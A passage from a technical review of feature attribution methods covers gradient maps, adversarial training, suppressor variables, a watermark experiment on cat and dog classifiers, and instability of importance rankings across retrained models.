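h(x) = Σ [ max(0, 3xᵢ − 1) − max(0, −3xᵢ − 1) ], summed over i = 1 to 5

which ignores any coordinate between −1/3 and 1/3. For the example input, h is 2, the same as f, but its slope is 3 in the third coordinate and zero in all the others. Under the same attack, the third coordinate still adds 0.95 and the other four subtract 0.05 each, so h remains positive at 0.75.

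They prove that h has the right gradients but not that adversarial training produces h. Their conjecture is for attack budgets close to 0.5, but with five signal coordinates, these weights fail at budgets above 0.4. A function that ignored a wider range around zero would withstand larger attacks and have the same pattern of gradients. In their experiment, the gradients of a network trained against changes of up to 0.35 marked only the coordinate with the signal.

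### Sensitivity and use

The gradients could be defended as correct. For the example input, lowering the first coordinate by 0.1 lowers f by 0.2, as much as lowering the third by 0.1 would, so the two slopes should be equal. In BlockMNIST, the digit could have been in the other block, so strokes drawn there may well change the output, and the large gradients in that block reflect a real sensitivity of the network.

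Shah and colleagues concede that this behaviour seems natural in hindsight. But they object that people usually use attributions to find the parts of a particular image that led to the prediction. Someone who sees large scores on the pattern will conclude that it was relevant, although the network reaches the same answer without it.

The two sides are using different meanings of "matters". The patterned block should be marked for a security engineer who wants to know where tampering could change the answer, but not for a doctor who wants to know which part of a scan led to a diagnosis. The gradient suits the engineer's purpose because it measures sensitivity, and the error is to assume that the model used the pixels it is sensitive to. The ranking assumption still fails for the doctor, who is closer to the typical user. A large gradient also doesn't show what would happen if something in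 the world changed. Sarpong and Commey warn that gradient scores become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

### The same predictions with different gradients

Even as a measure of sensitivity, the gradient of a class score has a weakness. A classifier usually turns its raw scores f₁, f₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σ exp(fⱼ), summed over all classes j

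Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, because exp(g(x)) cancels. For example, if the scores for cat and dog are 2 and 1, the probabilities are 73% and 27%. Adding 100 times the value of the top left pixel to both scores doesn't change the probabilities for any image, but that pixel will then probably rank first for both classes.

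The gradient of a probability, or of the difference between two scores, avoids this problem because g cancels there too. But it can still change a lot when the function barely changes. Srinivas and Fleuret show that adding a tiny, rapid wave, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes its value by at most ε but its slope by as much as mε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 1,000,000, the slope can change by 1,000.

These constructions don't explain what Shah and colleagues found. Adding g doesn't change the gradients of the loss, yet those gradients also gave negative values on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 for k below 30%. The ten-coordinate classifier has only one score, so an added term cannot cancel out.

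Gradients often look sensible even though they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because a classifier's scores also roughly describe how common each image is within a class. The gradient of the cat score would then show which changes make a picture more typical of cats, rather than what distinguishes cats from dogs. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, with terms added to the training objective to strengthen or weaken the match between the scores and the real images. When they deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first, networks with a closer match kept their accuracy better, and the network with a weakened match did worst.

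Srinivas and Fleuret also used each network's gradients to rank pixels for the ordinary network. Gradients from the networks with a closer match scored higher than the ordinary network's own. This helps anyone who wants a map of the object, but it is awkward for the idea of faithfulness, because a map that describes one network scored best as an explanation of another. Training for better gradients also lowered accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20% with the term that directly improved the match, and to 76.60% with a simpler penalty on large gradients. They advise against explaining predictions with gradients of raw scores, but if there is no alternative, they recommend using networks trained in one of these two ways.

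### What robust training repairs

Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that adversarial training might have similar effects, since it also tends to limit gradient size. Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a result of this kind for networks with one hidden layer. As the data and the network grow and the budget shrinks, training selects a classifier with the lowest achievable loss that also keeps a combination of two quantities small: a measure of complexity and the average sum of the absolute slopes. The training goal in the proof matches that of adversarial training exactly only for certain loss functions.

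An attacker who can move every coordinate by a small ε can lower the output by about ε times the sum of the slopes. In the ten-coordinate example, f and h both give the input a score of 2, but the attacker can lower f by about 10ε, because it has five slopes of 2, and h by only about 3ε, because it has a single slope of 3. The easiest way to reduce the sum is to have a few large slopes and many zeros, which produces a sparse map.

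A sparse or stable map can still mark the wrong pixels. Shah and colleagues give the example of a map that is identical for every image, which is perfectly stable but explains nothing. Much recent work still concentrates on sparsity and stability. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) links unstable gradients to how sharply the learned function curves, and lists adversarial training, smoother activation functions and direct penalties on curvature among the remedies.

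Bhusal and colleagues measured how adversarial training changes gradient maps on three image datasets. On CIFAR-10, it raised the maps' Gini index from 0.49 to 0.68. The index is 0 when the scores are spread evenly across pixels and approaches 1 when a few pixels have nearly all of the total. The maps also changed less when noise was added to the image. But on all three datasets they changed more relative to changes in the network's output, so two images with nearly the same outputs could have noticeably different maps. Blurring the network's internal feature maps during training partly reversed this increase.

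Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.9% to 80.5% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.3% to 70.8% on ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet. Few people would accept such losses for a better heat-map. Bhusal and colleagues report that the blurring didn't reduce faithfulness on a version of the ROAD test. They also report that 65 participants found the resulting maps more trustworthy, which is evidence of plausibility.

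*Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) objects that a stable map may point to a misleading region, and adds an objective for the explanations to adversarial training. The best evidence that robust training improves the ranking itself is still Shah and colleagues' combination of DiffROAR and BlockMNIST. But the better ranking applies to the robust network, so a hospital that already uses an ordinary classifier can't explain that classifier's decisions with a robust network's gradients.

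### Adapting a model so that its attributions can be checked

Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, try to stay closer to the original model. They divide each image into a signal, the smallest part that carries all the information about the class, and a distractor, which carries none. In a photograph of a camel, the sky might be the distractor. If painting the sky grey changes an ordinary network's prediction, an attribution method that erases parts of the image will score the sky as important. Adversarial training doesn't directly address this because it protects against small changes everywhere, not against the complete removal of irrelevant regions.

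They define an attribution as the smallest set of pixels that keeps the output nearly unchanged when a chosen filling replaces all the others. They prove that this attribution recovers the signal exactly if the network tolerates the filling in the right way, the network is the best possible predictor, and the signal contains no redundancy. The last two conditions are demanding. For example, if two parts of an image each identify the camel, the signal is redundant, and the smallest sufficient set needs only one of them.

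Their method, distractor erasure tuning or DiET, starts with a copy of the original network and a mask that keeps every pixel. It alternates between two steps:

- It shrinks the mask for each image while holding the network's output nearly constant.
- It adjusts the network so that it gives the same output for the masked image as for the whole one, and stays close to the original network's output.

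In one test, Bhalla and colleagues added a faint patch of noise to every chest X-ray labelled normal. When they moved the patches to the pneumonia images, the network's accuracy fell from 100% to 0%, so they knew that it relied on the patch alone. They then scored each method by dividing the area shared by its top-ranked pixels and the patch by the total area the two covered. DiET scored 0.821. The next best method, FullGrad, which also uses gradients from inside the network, scored 0.528, and the input gradient scored 0.017. On digits hidden among smaller digits and noise, DiET scored 0.461, FullGrad 0.389 and the input gradient 0.117.

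Bhalla and colleagues also trained networks to have meaningless gradients in the top left corner without losing accuracy, which is a practical version of adding g. Gradient methods did much worse on these networks, while DiET's results hardly changed.

DiET needs the full training data as well as the model, and its final masks mark each pixel only as in or out, without ranking the chosen ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* argues for this kind of approach in general, on the grounds that explanations added after ordinary training carry no guarantee because the model never learned to support them. But changing the training also changes the model being explained. The adapted networks gave the same answer as the originals on at least 99.5% of whole images, and DiET's rankings generally beat gradient rankings when Bhalla and colleagues tested them on the original networks.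 Even so, two networks can agree on every answer and use different evidence. The X-ray data had only one piece of evidence to use, whereas an ordinary photograph of a camel may have several, such as the hump, the legs and the sand.

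## Inputs that rank high without carrying information about the answer

The hump, the legs and the sand are all evidence that a photograph shows a camel. A model can also depend on an input that is no evidence for the answer by itself. Suppose a disease raises blood pressure and is equally common at all ages, while blood pressure also rises with age in healthy people. Age alone doesn't help predict the disease, but a model that has both numbers can subtract the part of the blood pressure due to age, and so predict better than from blood pressure alone. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives age in such a case as an example of a suppressor variable, an input that is statistically independent of the target but improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another input. The bonus in the loan model was also a suppressor, because the lender needs it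 to work out steady income from deposits.

A suppressor matters in the sense that removing it changes the model's output, but not in the sense of being associated with the target. Researchers disagree about which sense an attribution should follow.

### A second input that contains only noise

Let the target z be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let η be random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model has two inputs:

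x₁ = z + η and x₂ = η

The best predictor is f = x₁ − x₂, which always equals z. A model with only x₁ would get 16% of cases wrong if the noise is normally distributed, and a model with only x₂ would do no better than chance. Yet the two inputs have weights of the same size in f.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analyse a more general version of this example, which goes back to a 2014 paper by Haufe and others. The noise in x₁ has standard deviation s₁, x₂ is noise with standard deviation s₂, and the correlation between the two is c. The best estimate of the noise in x₁, given x₂, is (c × s₁/s₂) × x₂. The best classifier subtracts this estimate from x₁, so its weights have the ratio

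w₂ / w₁ = −c × s₁ / s₂

With c = −0.8, s₁ = 1 and s₂² = 0.15, the weight of the suppressor x₂ is about twice that of the only informative input. Including x₂ lowers the classifier's error rate from 16% to 5%.

The factor of two depends on units. The weight on x₂ is large because x₂ varies little, just as the slope for card use grew when the lender wrote it as a fraction. If we rescale both inputs to the same spread, the suppressor x₂ no longer outranks the informative input x₁ in this example, but its weight is still 0.57 times that of x₁. After rescaling, no choice of c, s₁ and s₂ can give x₂ the larger weight.

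A suppressor can also rank first in a particular case, whatever the units. For f = x₁ − x₂, a case with z = 1 and η = −0.8 has x₁ = 0.2, x₂ = −0.8 and an output of 1. The scores with a baseline of zero are as follows.

| Method | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 1 | −1 |
| Gradient times input, occlusion, Integrated Gradients | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| SHAP, absent inputs filled in without regard to the known ones | 0.2 | 0.8 |
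| SHAP, absent inputs filled in from the known ones | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Covariance with the output ("Pattern") | 1 | 0 |

Most of the methods give x₂ four times the score of x₁. These scores correctly predict the effect of removing each input, since setting x₂ to zero lowers the output from 1 to 0.2, while setting x₁ to zero lowers it only to 0.8.

Wilming and colleagues derive formulas for these methods and several others. LIME, whose coefficients approximate the model's weights here, also gives the suppressor a nonzero score whenever the noise is correlated. LRP in its usual form does the same, as does permutation importance, which shuffles one column among the examples and measures how much the error grows. For f, shuffling x₂ raises the average squared error from 0 to 2, and shuffling x₁ raises it to 4. Averaged over the data, permutation importance ranks the informative input first but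 gives the suppressor half its score.

The score of 0.4 for x₂ in the fourth row of the table is more surprising, because x₂ has no relationship with the target. Chen and colleagues described this kind of SHAP as true to the data, and *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) also recommends it for exploring relationships within the data. The score is above zero because the calculation also includes what x₂ adds once x₁ is known. Given only x₁ = 0.2, the expected output is about 0.2, because a value so close to zero is weak evidence for either class. Adding x₂ raises the output to 1, a gain of about 0.8. When x₂ comes first, it adds nothing. The average of the two contributions is about 0.4.

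A few methods do give x₂ exactly zero. Pattern, from the 2014 paper, scores each input by its covariance with the model's output. The output equals z, and z is unrelated to η, so the covariance for x₂ is zero. The feature importance ranking measure takes the average output at each value of an input and scores the input by how much that average varies. Both methods compare an input with the output across the whole dataset, one input at a time, and neither measures how the output would change if x₂ changed and x₁ stayed the same.

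### Association with the target or use by the model

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) argues that an input should be called important only if it is statistically dependent on the target. Haufe and colleagues turn this requirement into a test for attribution methods, the statistical association property. A method has the property if it gives nonzero scores only to inputs associated with the target. They argue that people already assume this property when they use attributions to check models, make scientific discoveries or decide what to change in the world.

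A radiologist who sees a cancer classifier's heat map highlight tissue unrelated to cancer may conclude that the classifier is wrong, although it may be using that tissue to correct for the brightness of the scan. A geneticist who follows up the top-ranked genes could spend years on one that the model uses only to cancel measurement noise.

Suppose we choose an intervention by finding the smallest change to the case above that brings the output down to 0. This change lowers x₁ by 0.5 and raises x₂ by 0.5, but x₂ has no effect on z. Changing x₁ wouldn't affect z either, because x₁ is a consequence of z, as a symptom is of a disease. An input must therefore be associated with z to be a useful target for intervention, but association is far from sufficient.

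Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a different standard, under which an attribution should measure how a model's output responds when the number fed into it changes. They treat the model as a technical system whose inputs cause its output, and they distinguish the input number from a feature of an object in the world. Their paper is about how SHAP should fill in absent inputs, but the argument also applies to suppressors.

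This separation clears up what it means to "use" an input. Haufe and colleagues question whether f can be said to base its decision on x₂ at all, because its output is statistically independent of x₂. If the noise changes, x₁ and x₂ change together and the output stays the same. But if a clerk mistypes x₂, only the recorded value changes, and the output changes by the full size of the error. In the medical example, an older patient population would not change the model's average prediction, but a wrong date of birth would change that patient's prediction.

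Someone who maintains the model therefore needs to know about x₂. If the sensor that records it breaks and returns unrelated noise of the same size, f gets 24% of cases wrong, while a model that never had x₂ gets 16% wrong. The person who decides which columns to keep collecting also needs to know about x₂, as does an applicant deciding which entries on her form to check.

A protected attribute such as sex or race is harder to classify. Haufe and colleagues point out that a hiring model may put weight on it because it predicts performance in the data, or because the model is removing its influence from other columns. The first might be discrimination, while the second might be an attempt to prevent it. An attribution method that reports which inputs the model uses will flag both cases. An auditor would want to look at both, but she can't tell from the score which one she has found.

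A serious difficulty with the association requirement is that it excludes inputs that are informative only in combination. Let two inputs each be +1 or −1 at random, and let the target be their product. Neither input alone is associated with the target, but together they determine it. A method with the statistical association property must give both a score of zero, and Pattern does. *cc-Shapley* (2026) objects more generally that interactions between variables can create information that no variable has by itself. Haufe and colleagues list discovering complex interactions among genes as a purpose attributions should serve, but their requirement would exclude interactions in which no single gene is associated with the outcome. Wilming and colleagues limit their analysis to a linear example and leave interactions to later work.

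Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, treat the disagreement as being about which question to ask, not which method to use. They define several senses in which an input can be irrelevant. In the example, x₂ is irrelevant in that it has no association with the target and no causal effect on it. It is relevant in that it adds information once x₁ is known, lowers the best achievable error, and appears in the model's formula. They advise against comparing two methods in a benchmark unless both address the same sense of relevance.

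That seems right, and it mostly settles the question for the ranking assumption, which is about what matters to the prediction, because x₂ does matter to it. A high score for a suppressor is an error only if the method's users take it as a sign of association. Haufe and colleagues document that users often do.

Researchers can get the missing information by combining a model that uses many inputs with a statistical test of each input alone, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) note in *Feature salience*. An input that the model uses and that is associated with the target is ordinary evidence. If the model uses an input that has no such association, the input is a suppressor or, as in the product example, part of an interaction. An input that is associated with the target but that the model doesn't use resembles the stated salary in the loan data. This check is easy for a table with 20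 columns but much less informative for photographs, because the same pixel shows a different part of the object in each picture.

### Cats and dogs with a watermark

Clark and colleagues asked how far this distinction holds in image classifiers. They started from a well-known success of LRP, reported by Lapuschkin and colleagues in 2019. LRP maps for a classifier of horses and cars had highlighted a photographer's watermark, which appeared mostly in pictures of one class. The 2019 study did not compare this classifier with a model for which the watermark was useless, but many people took the result as proof that attributions can expose a model that relies on a shortcut.

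In a preprint from February 2026, Clark and colleagues made three versions of a dataset of 9,600 cat and dog pictures. In the first, a translucent watermark with a logo and text covered part of the image in 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was informative about the class. In the second, the watermark appeared in half of the pictures of each class, so it was uninformative. The third had no watermarks. They trained 25 networks on each version and tested them on all three. The table gives the chance, in per cent, that a network scores a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

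| Watermark in training | Tested with informative watermark | Tested with uninformative watermark | Tested without watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informative | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Uninformative | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| Absent | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks in the top row used the watermark as a clue, since they lost 13 points once it no longer indicated the class. Those in the middle row did equally well on all three test sets.

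If attributions reflected this difference, the watermark should score much higher in the top-row networks. To measure it, Clark and colleagues divided the average absolute score of a watermark pixel by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 2 means that watermark pixels score twice as high as the average pixel. They computed it for the same test pictures with and without the watermark, using five methods at their default settings. Besides deconvolution and Integrated Gradients, these were Gradient SHAP, which estimates SHAP scores from gradients, and two variants of LRP that divide relevance by different rules. The ratios for cat pictures with the watermark were:

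| Method | Informative in training | Uninformative in training | Absent in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.87 | 1.70 | 2.38 |
| LRP-ε | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Edge filter (no network) | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |
| Pixel values (no network) | 1.40 | 1.40 | 1.40 |

When these pictures had no watermark, the five methods gave ratios between 0.99 and 1.24 for the same area. Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variance in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% or 3%. The results were similar when the watermark was at a random position in each picture.

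Clark and colleagues conclude that attributions respond mainly to a structure's brightness or contrast in the test image, and hardly at all to what the network learned. They warn that this may also explain earlier successes, because brain lesions and cancer cells tend to stand out from their surroundings. Tests that insert bright artificial lesions into scans could overrate a method for the same reason.

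### Whether the networks responded to the watermark

The 2–3% figure understates the effect of training because it pools pictures with and without the watermark, and those without it had ratios close to 1 whatever the network had learned. The increase caused by the watermark shows the effect more clearly. For cats, the increase with LRP-αβ was 1.10 when the watermark had been informative, about 40% higher than the 0.79 when it had not. With Integrated Gradients, the increases were 0.78 and 0.69. If the comparison includes the networks that had never seen a watermark, the training version explains 8% to 31% of the variance. Clark and colleagues accept that novelty and information about the class both have some influence.

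A network can also respond to a watermark that carries no information about the class. The networks trained without watermarks had the highest ratios, and they also lost accuracy when watermarks appeared at test time. The loss was greatest on the test set in which most of the dogs had a watermark. This suggests that the mark tended to push their outputs towards "cat", though results varied widely between networks. If the mark did move the output, a high score for it is correct in the sense that removing the mark would change the output, and a user would want to know that.

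The networks trained with uninformative watermarks need another explanation, because their accuracy barely depended on the mark. The mark may have acted as a suppressor. To recognise an ear underneath a translucent logo, a network has to cancel the logo, much as f cancels η, and this gives the watermark pixels nonzero scores. The ratio hides the cancelling because it uses absolute values. If one watermark pixel scores +5 and its neighbour −5, they have no net effect on the output but count as 10 in the ratio.

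Clark and colleagues rejected suppression as the main cause because networks that had no watermark to suppress in training gave even higher ratios. That conclusion doesn't follow if the high ratios have different causes in different networks. A direct test would compare each picture's output with and without the watermark, and also sum the signed scores in the watermark's area. The study reports the networks' accuracy but not how much individual outputs changed.

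Even so, the comparison between informative and uninformative training is a problem for anyone using a heat-map to find shortcuts. Only one group of networks relied on the watermark, but the two groups had similar Integrated Gradients ratios, 1.89 and 1.72. A user who has only one network and sees a bright watermark on its map can't tell which group the network belongs to. She would learn more by removing the watermark from some pictures, adding it to others and measuring accuracy. Clark and colleagues report this kind of test in their first table, and Bhalla and colleagues did one with patches on chest X-rays.

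The ratio also doesn't show where the watermark would rank. A watermark with twice the average score could still rank below the cat's face, and Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the animals may score as high as the watermark or higher. They tested one network design for each task, but their code is public, so it should be easy to repeat the study with other designs and with signed scores.

### The effect of multiplying by the pixel value

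Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average slope by the pixel's distance from a baseline. With a black baseline, that distance is the pixel's brightness. If a light watermark raises a pixel from 0.3 to 0.8 and the slope stays the same, the score becomes 2.7 times as large, even though the network's sensitivity to that pixel hasn't changed. LRP has a similar factor in the first layer, where a pixel's contribution is its value times a weight.

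Clark and colleagues checked for this by reversing the colour code, so that 0 meant the brightest value and 1 the darkest. The pictures contained the same information, and new networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the ratio in all three groups of networks. With Integrated Gradients, it lowered the ratio in two groups and made no visible difference in the third. Only deconvolution and, for the most part, LRP-αβ still scored the area higher when the watermark was there.

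The reversal is strong evidence that multiplication by the pixel value causes much of the effect for those three methods. It also counts against conspicuousness as the explanation, because the watermark is equally conspicuous to a person under either code. For Integrated Gradients, the reversal is better described as changing the zero baseline from a black picture to a white one. A light logo is far from black and close to white, so its scores fell. The result is therefore partly about a default setting, but many people use that default, and few of them would expect the colour code to determine whether a watermark appears on the map.

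Deconvolution doesn't multiply by the pixel value. With the ordinary colour code, the watermark raised its ratio for cats by only 0.33 in the networks with informative training, less than half the increase for any of the other methods. That fits the same explanation, but the increase was almost as large (0.28) after uninformative training, so multiplication can't account for everything. Deconvolution and LRP-αβ behaved more like the edge filter, whose output doesn't depend on the colour code.

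In the second study, Clark and colleagues changed the lightness of whole pictures. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and stored each pixel as hue, lightness and saturation. In the informative version, they darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. In the uninformative version, they darkened a quarter of each class and brightened another quarter. In the control version, every picture had the same distribution of lightness. Networks trained on the informative version scored 96.8% on similar pictures but 64.3% on the uninformative ones, so they relied heavily on lightness.

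The measure here was the size of the lightness numbers' scores relative to the average for all three kinds of number. In the informative version, dark and bright pictures both contain a clue to the class, so a method that tracked the clue should raise the relative lightness scores for both. Four of the five methods raised them for bright pictures and lowered them for dark ones, whatever the network had learned. Multiplication would produce this pattern, because darkening a picture brings its lightness numbers closer to zero.

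Deconvolution, which left out the multiplication, was again the exception. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both dark and bright pictures when lightness had been informative in training, and showed no noticeable difference for the other networks. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that this is the desired behaviour. But it is hard to reconcile with their broader conclusion that attributions are largely independent of the model, since deconvolution did reflect what the networks had learned, though only weakly.

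### Replacing a network's weights with random numbers

An older, more basic control tests whether a heat-map depends on the trained network at all. According to Raskutti and colleagues' summary, Adebayo and colleagues found in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some attribution methods hardly respond to changes in the model or in the labels it learned from. To test dependence on the model, a researcher computes a map, replaces the network's weights with random numbers and computes the map again. If the two maps look alike, the first can't depend much on what the network learned.

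Haufe and colleagues class this test as a variant of the usual faithfulness tests, which they criticise for neglecting how the data arose. The function f = x₁ − x₂ shows why passing the test is not enough. Its input gradient is the pair of weights, so randomising the weights changes the gradient completely, and the gradient passes. Yet it still gives the suppressor a score as large in magnitude as the informative input's.

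A method can also fail the test even though its scores are correct. Gradient times input gave scores of 0.2 to x₁ = 0.2 and 0.8 to x₂ = −0.8. Suppose both weights are now drawn at random from the same normal distribution centred on zero. Because x₂ is four times the size of x₁, it still ranks first by absolute value about 84% of the time. The order reverses only when the weight on x₁ is more than four times the size of the weight on x₂. The scores correctly give the effect of removing each input from each random model, but a researcher who compared the rankings would conclude that the method mostly ignores the model. Bright pixels in photographs can keep their high scores in the same way, so part of the picture remains visible on the map even when the network has learned nothing.

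Randomising a network's weights destroys everything it learned, so the researcher knows that the model has changed but not which pixels should gain or lose importance. Clark and colleagues changed one thing that the networks could learn, and they knew where in the picture any difference should appear. Their comparison is closer to the question a user has about a suspicious watermark, but it requires training several new networks, whereas anyone with access to a network's weights can randomise them in minutes.

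## Correlated inputs and rankings that change between equally good models

Retraining a network with a new random seed, unlike randomising its weights, usually produces a model about as accurate as the original. The two models' attribution rankings may still differ. This is most likely when two inputs carry nearly the same information, because a model can then rely on either.

### Two records of the same income

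Suppose a lender wants to estimate applicants' steady income and has two records of it, p from payslips and t from tax returns. Each record equals the true income plus an independent error of about $500, while true income varies by about $10,000 between applicants, so the two records have a correlation above 0.99. One trained model computes f₁ = p and another computes f₂ = t, and both typically miss the true income by about $500.

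Suppose an applicant's records are both $5,000 below average, and the average is the baseline. In thousands of dollars, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values all score p at −5 and t at 0 in the payslip model, and p at 0 and t at −5 in the tax model. Each ranking is correct for its own model, because changing the input scored 0 doesn't change that model's output. But it would be wrong to conclude from the payslip model's scores that tax records carry no information about income. Each of these models ignores one record, unlike max(a, b), which uses both of its redundant inputs.

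A model that averaged the two records would be off by only about $350. The improvement over using one record is tiny next to the $10,000 spread, so training may well stop at a model that uses mostly one of them.

A ranking can also change because the software estimated the scores from a random sample, or because the analyst switched to another attribution method. These causes have different remedies, so it helps to measure their effects separately.

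### The Attribution Impossibility

*The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, turns the problem with retraining into a theorem. It concerns global rankings and defines three properties that a ranking might have:

- It is faithful to a model if it puts input j above input k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
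- It is complete if it puts one input above the other in every pair, with no ties.

"Complete" here is unrelated to the sum property, which is also called completeness (the preprint makes this distinction in a footnote). Scores of 2.5 for each record can add up correctly and still leave the ranking incomplete, because the two records tie.

The theorem assumes what the preprint calls the Rashomon property, which is that for any two inputs j and k in a correlated group, there are models f and f′ with

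φⱼ(f) > φₖ(f) and φₖ(f′) > φⱼ(f′)

where φ is now the size of an input's score over a whole dataset. The two income models satisfy this. Suppose some ranking had all three properties. Because it is complete, it puts one record above the other, say p above t. Because it is stable, it must keep that order for the tax model. But the tax model gives t the higher score, so a faithful ranking would have to put t above p. Starting with t above p leads to the same contradiction with the payslip model.

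The proof is short because the assumption already contains most of the conclusion. If two models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, no single ranking can match both, whatever the reason for the disagreement. It is harder to determine when equally accurate models actually disagree in this way.

The preprint's answer is a symmetry argument. Swapping columns p and t before they enter a model that scores p above t creates a new model. If the swap leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, the new model is exactly as accurate as the old one, but its scores for p and t are swapped. The argument applies to the income records because their errors are the same size. Real columns are rarely so interchangeable, and correlation alone is not enough for the argument to apply. In LendingClub's loan data, the applicant's age and length of credit history have a correlation of 0.86, but age matters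 about three times as much, and the order stayed stable under retraining.

In a dataset of breast tumour measurements, the perimeter and area of the largest cell nuclei changed order in 48% of comparisons between pairs of 50 models. These two inputs have a correlation of 0.98 and are almost equally important. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but different importance, changed order in 2% of comparisons. The preprint is inconsistent about how similar two inputs must be for their ranking to be unstable. For a correlation of 0.9 and true effects that differ by 0.2, the rate at which the inputs change order is 48% in one table and zero in another.

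The preprint surveys 77 public datasets, with 20 models trained on each. In 68% of the datasets, at least one correlated pair was ranked in the opposite order by three or more of the 20 models. The introduction overstates this result by presenting it as how often the "most important feature" changes, because an unstable pair anywhere in the ranking was enough. Datasets with more columns have more pairs that could qualify, and the share of datasets with an unstable pair rises from 35% of those with fewer than 20 columns to 93% of the rest.

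### How the type of model affects the scores

Gradient boosting builds decision trees in sequence, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. If the first tree splits on p, it uses up most of the signal that p and t share. The preprint derives a formula for the ratio between the two inputs' scores from an idealised version of this process. The ratio is 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the inputs, so the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. The theory treats the number of splits on each input as proportional to its score, but the ratio of split counts in simulations was between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth. The preprint therefore describes its formula as an order-of-magnitude prediction.

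A random forest trains its trees independently, so different trees rely more on different records, and the ratio approaches 1 as more trees are added. The scores become fairer, but the ranking doesn't necessarily become more stable, because scores of 2.51 and 2.49 can still swap order after retraining.

The preprint's result for Lasso, a linear regression with a penalty on the total size of the weights, is too strong. The preprint states that Lasso keeps exactly one input from each correlated group, which would make the ratio infinite at any positive correlation. But if the target is the sum of two inputs with equal spread and a correlation of 0.5, Lasso gives both the same weight, given unlimited data and a moderate penalty. Lasso often drops one of two nearly identical inputs, but it doesn't have to when the correlation is moderate.

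There is no general formula for neural networks. On the tumour data, 87% of all pairs had a flip rate above 10% across 20 networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees.

### Averaging over many models

The preprint proposes a remedy called DASH, which gives up completeness. The analyst trains perhaps 25 models with different seeds, computes each column's average absolute SHAP value in each model, and then averages across the models. Averaged over the two income models, p and t are equal. In practice two averages are almost never exactly equal, so the analyst also needs a rule for declaring a tie. The preprint divides the average difference between two columns by its standard error and treats the pair as tied if the result is below 1.96.

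On simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models lowered the flip rate from 18.7% to 3.7%. The most unstable pair in the tumour data still had a flip rate of 30% at 25 models. The preprint reports that this rate fell to zero at 50 models, but there were only 50 models to draw from. If each set was drawn without repeats, every set of 50 contained the same models, so the flip rate had to be zero. By the preprint's formula, lowering this pair's flip rate to 5% takes about 120 models.

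Even a perfectly stable average describes what models of this kind tend to use, but a particular model may differ. If the lender has deployed the payslip model, a tie between p and t is wrong for that model. The preprint acknowledges this, and for debugging a deployed model it recommends showing that model's own scores with a warning about instability. Another option is to score the two records as one item, "income", which gets −5 in both models. This doesn't require training more models, but the analyst has to decide which columns belong together.

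### What the machine-checked proof covers

The preprint comes with 305 theorems and lemmas checked in Lean 4, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. Most of the proofs are short, but 80 have at least five steps. The proof that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once assumes only the Rashomon property. Writing the proofs for Lean exposed two inconsistencies in an earlier version of the assumptions.

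The formulas for boosted trees depend on further assumptions, which the preprint states in Lean without proof. One is that an input's score is proportional to the number of times the trees split on it, and another gives that number as a function of ρ. A small artificial example in the preprint satisfies all its assumptions about models, which proves that they are consistent with each other but not that they hold for trained models. Proportionality requires a constant score per split, but on the tumour data it varied by about 35% of its mean for trees with a single split and by 66% for trees of depth six. The preprint also gives conflicting accounts of whether the rule for how fast averaging reduces the variance of the scores is proved or assumed in Lean.

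### Sampling error in the scores

Even with a fixed model, two runs of SHAP or LIME can give different rankings because both usually estimate their scores from random samples. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide a test of whether the top of a list would survive more sampling. (This is Giles Hooker, who did not work on ROAR.)

Suppose the top two estimated scores are 0.30 and 0.26, each with a standard error of 0.02. Their difference, 0.04, is 1.4 times its standard error of √(0.02² + 0.02²) = 0.028. When the runner-up is the hardest input to rule out, the test requires a ratio of at least 1.96 for an error rate of 5%, so the order of these two inputs remains uncertain. An ordinary one-sided test would require only 1.64. The higher threshold accounts for the chance that the top input ranks first because its estimate happened to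 come out high. Four times as many samples would halve the standard errors and, if the scores stayed the same, raise the ratio to 2.8.

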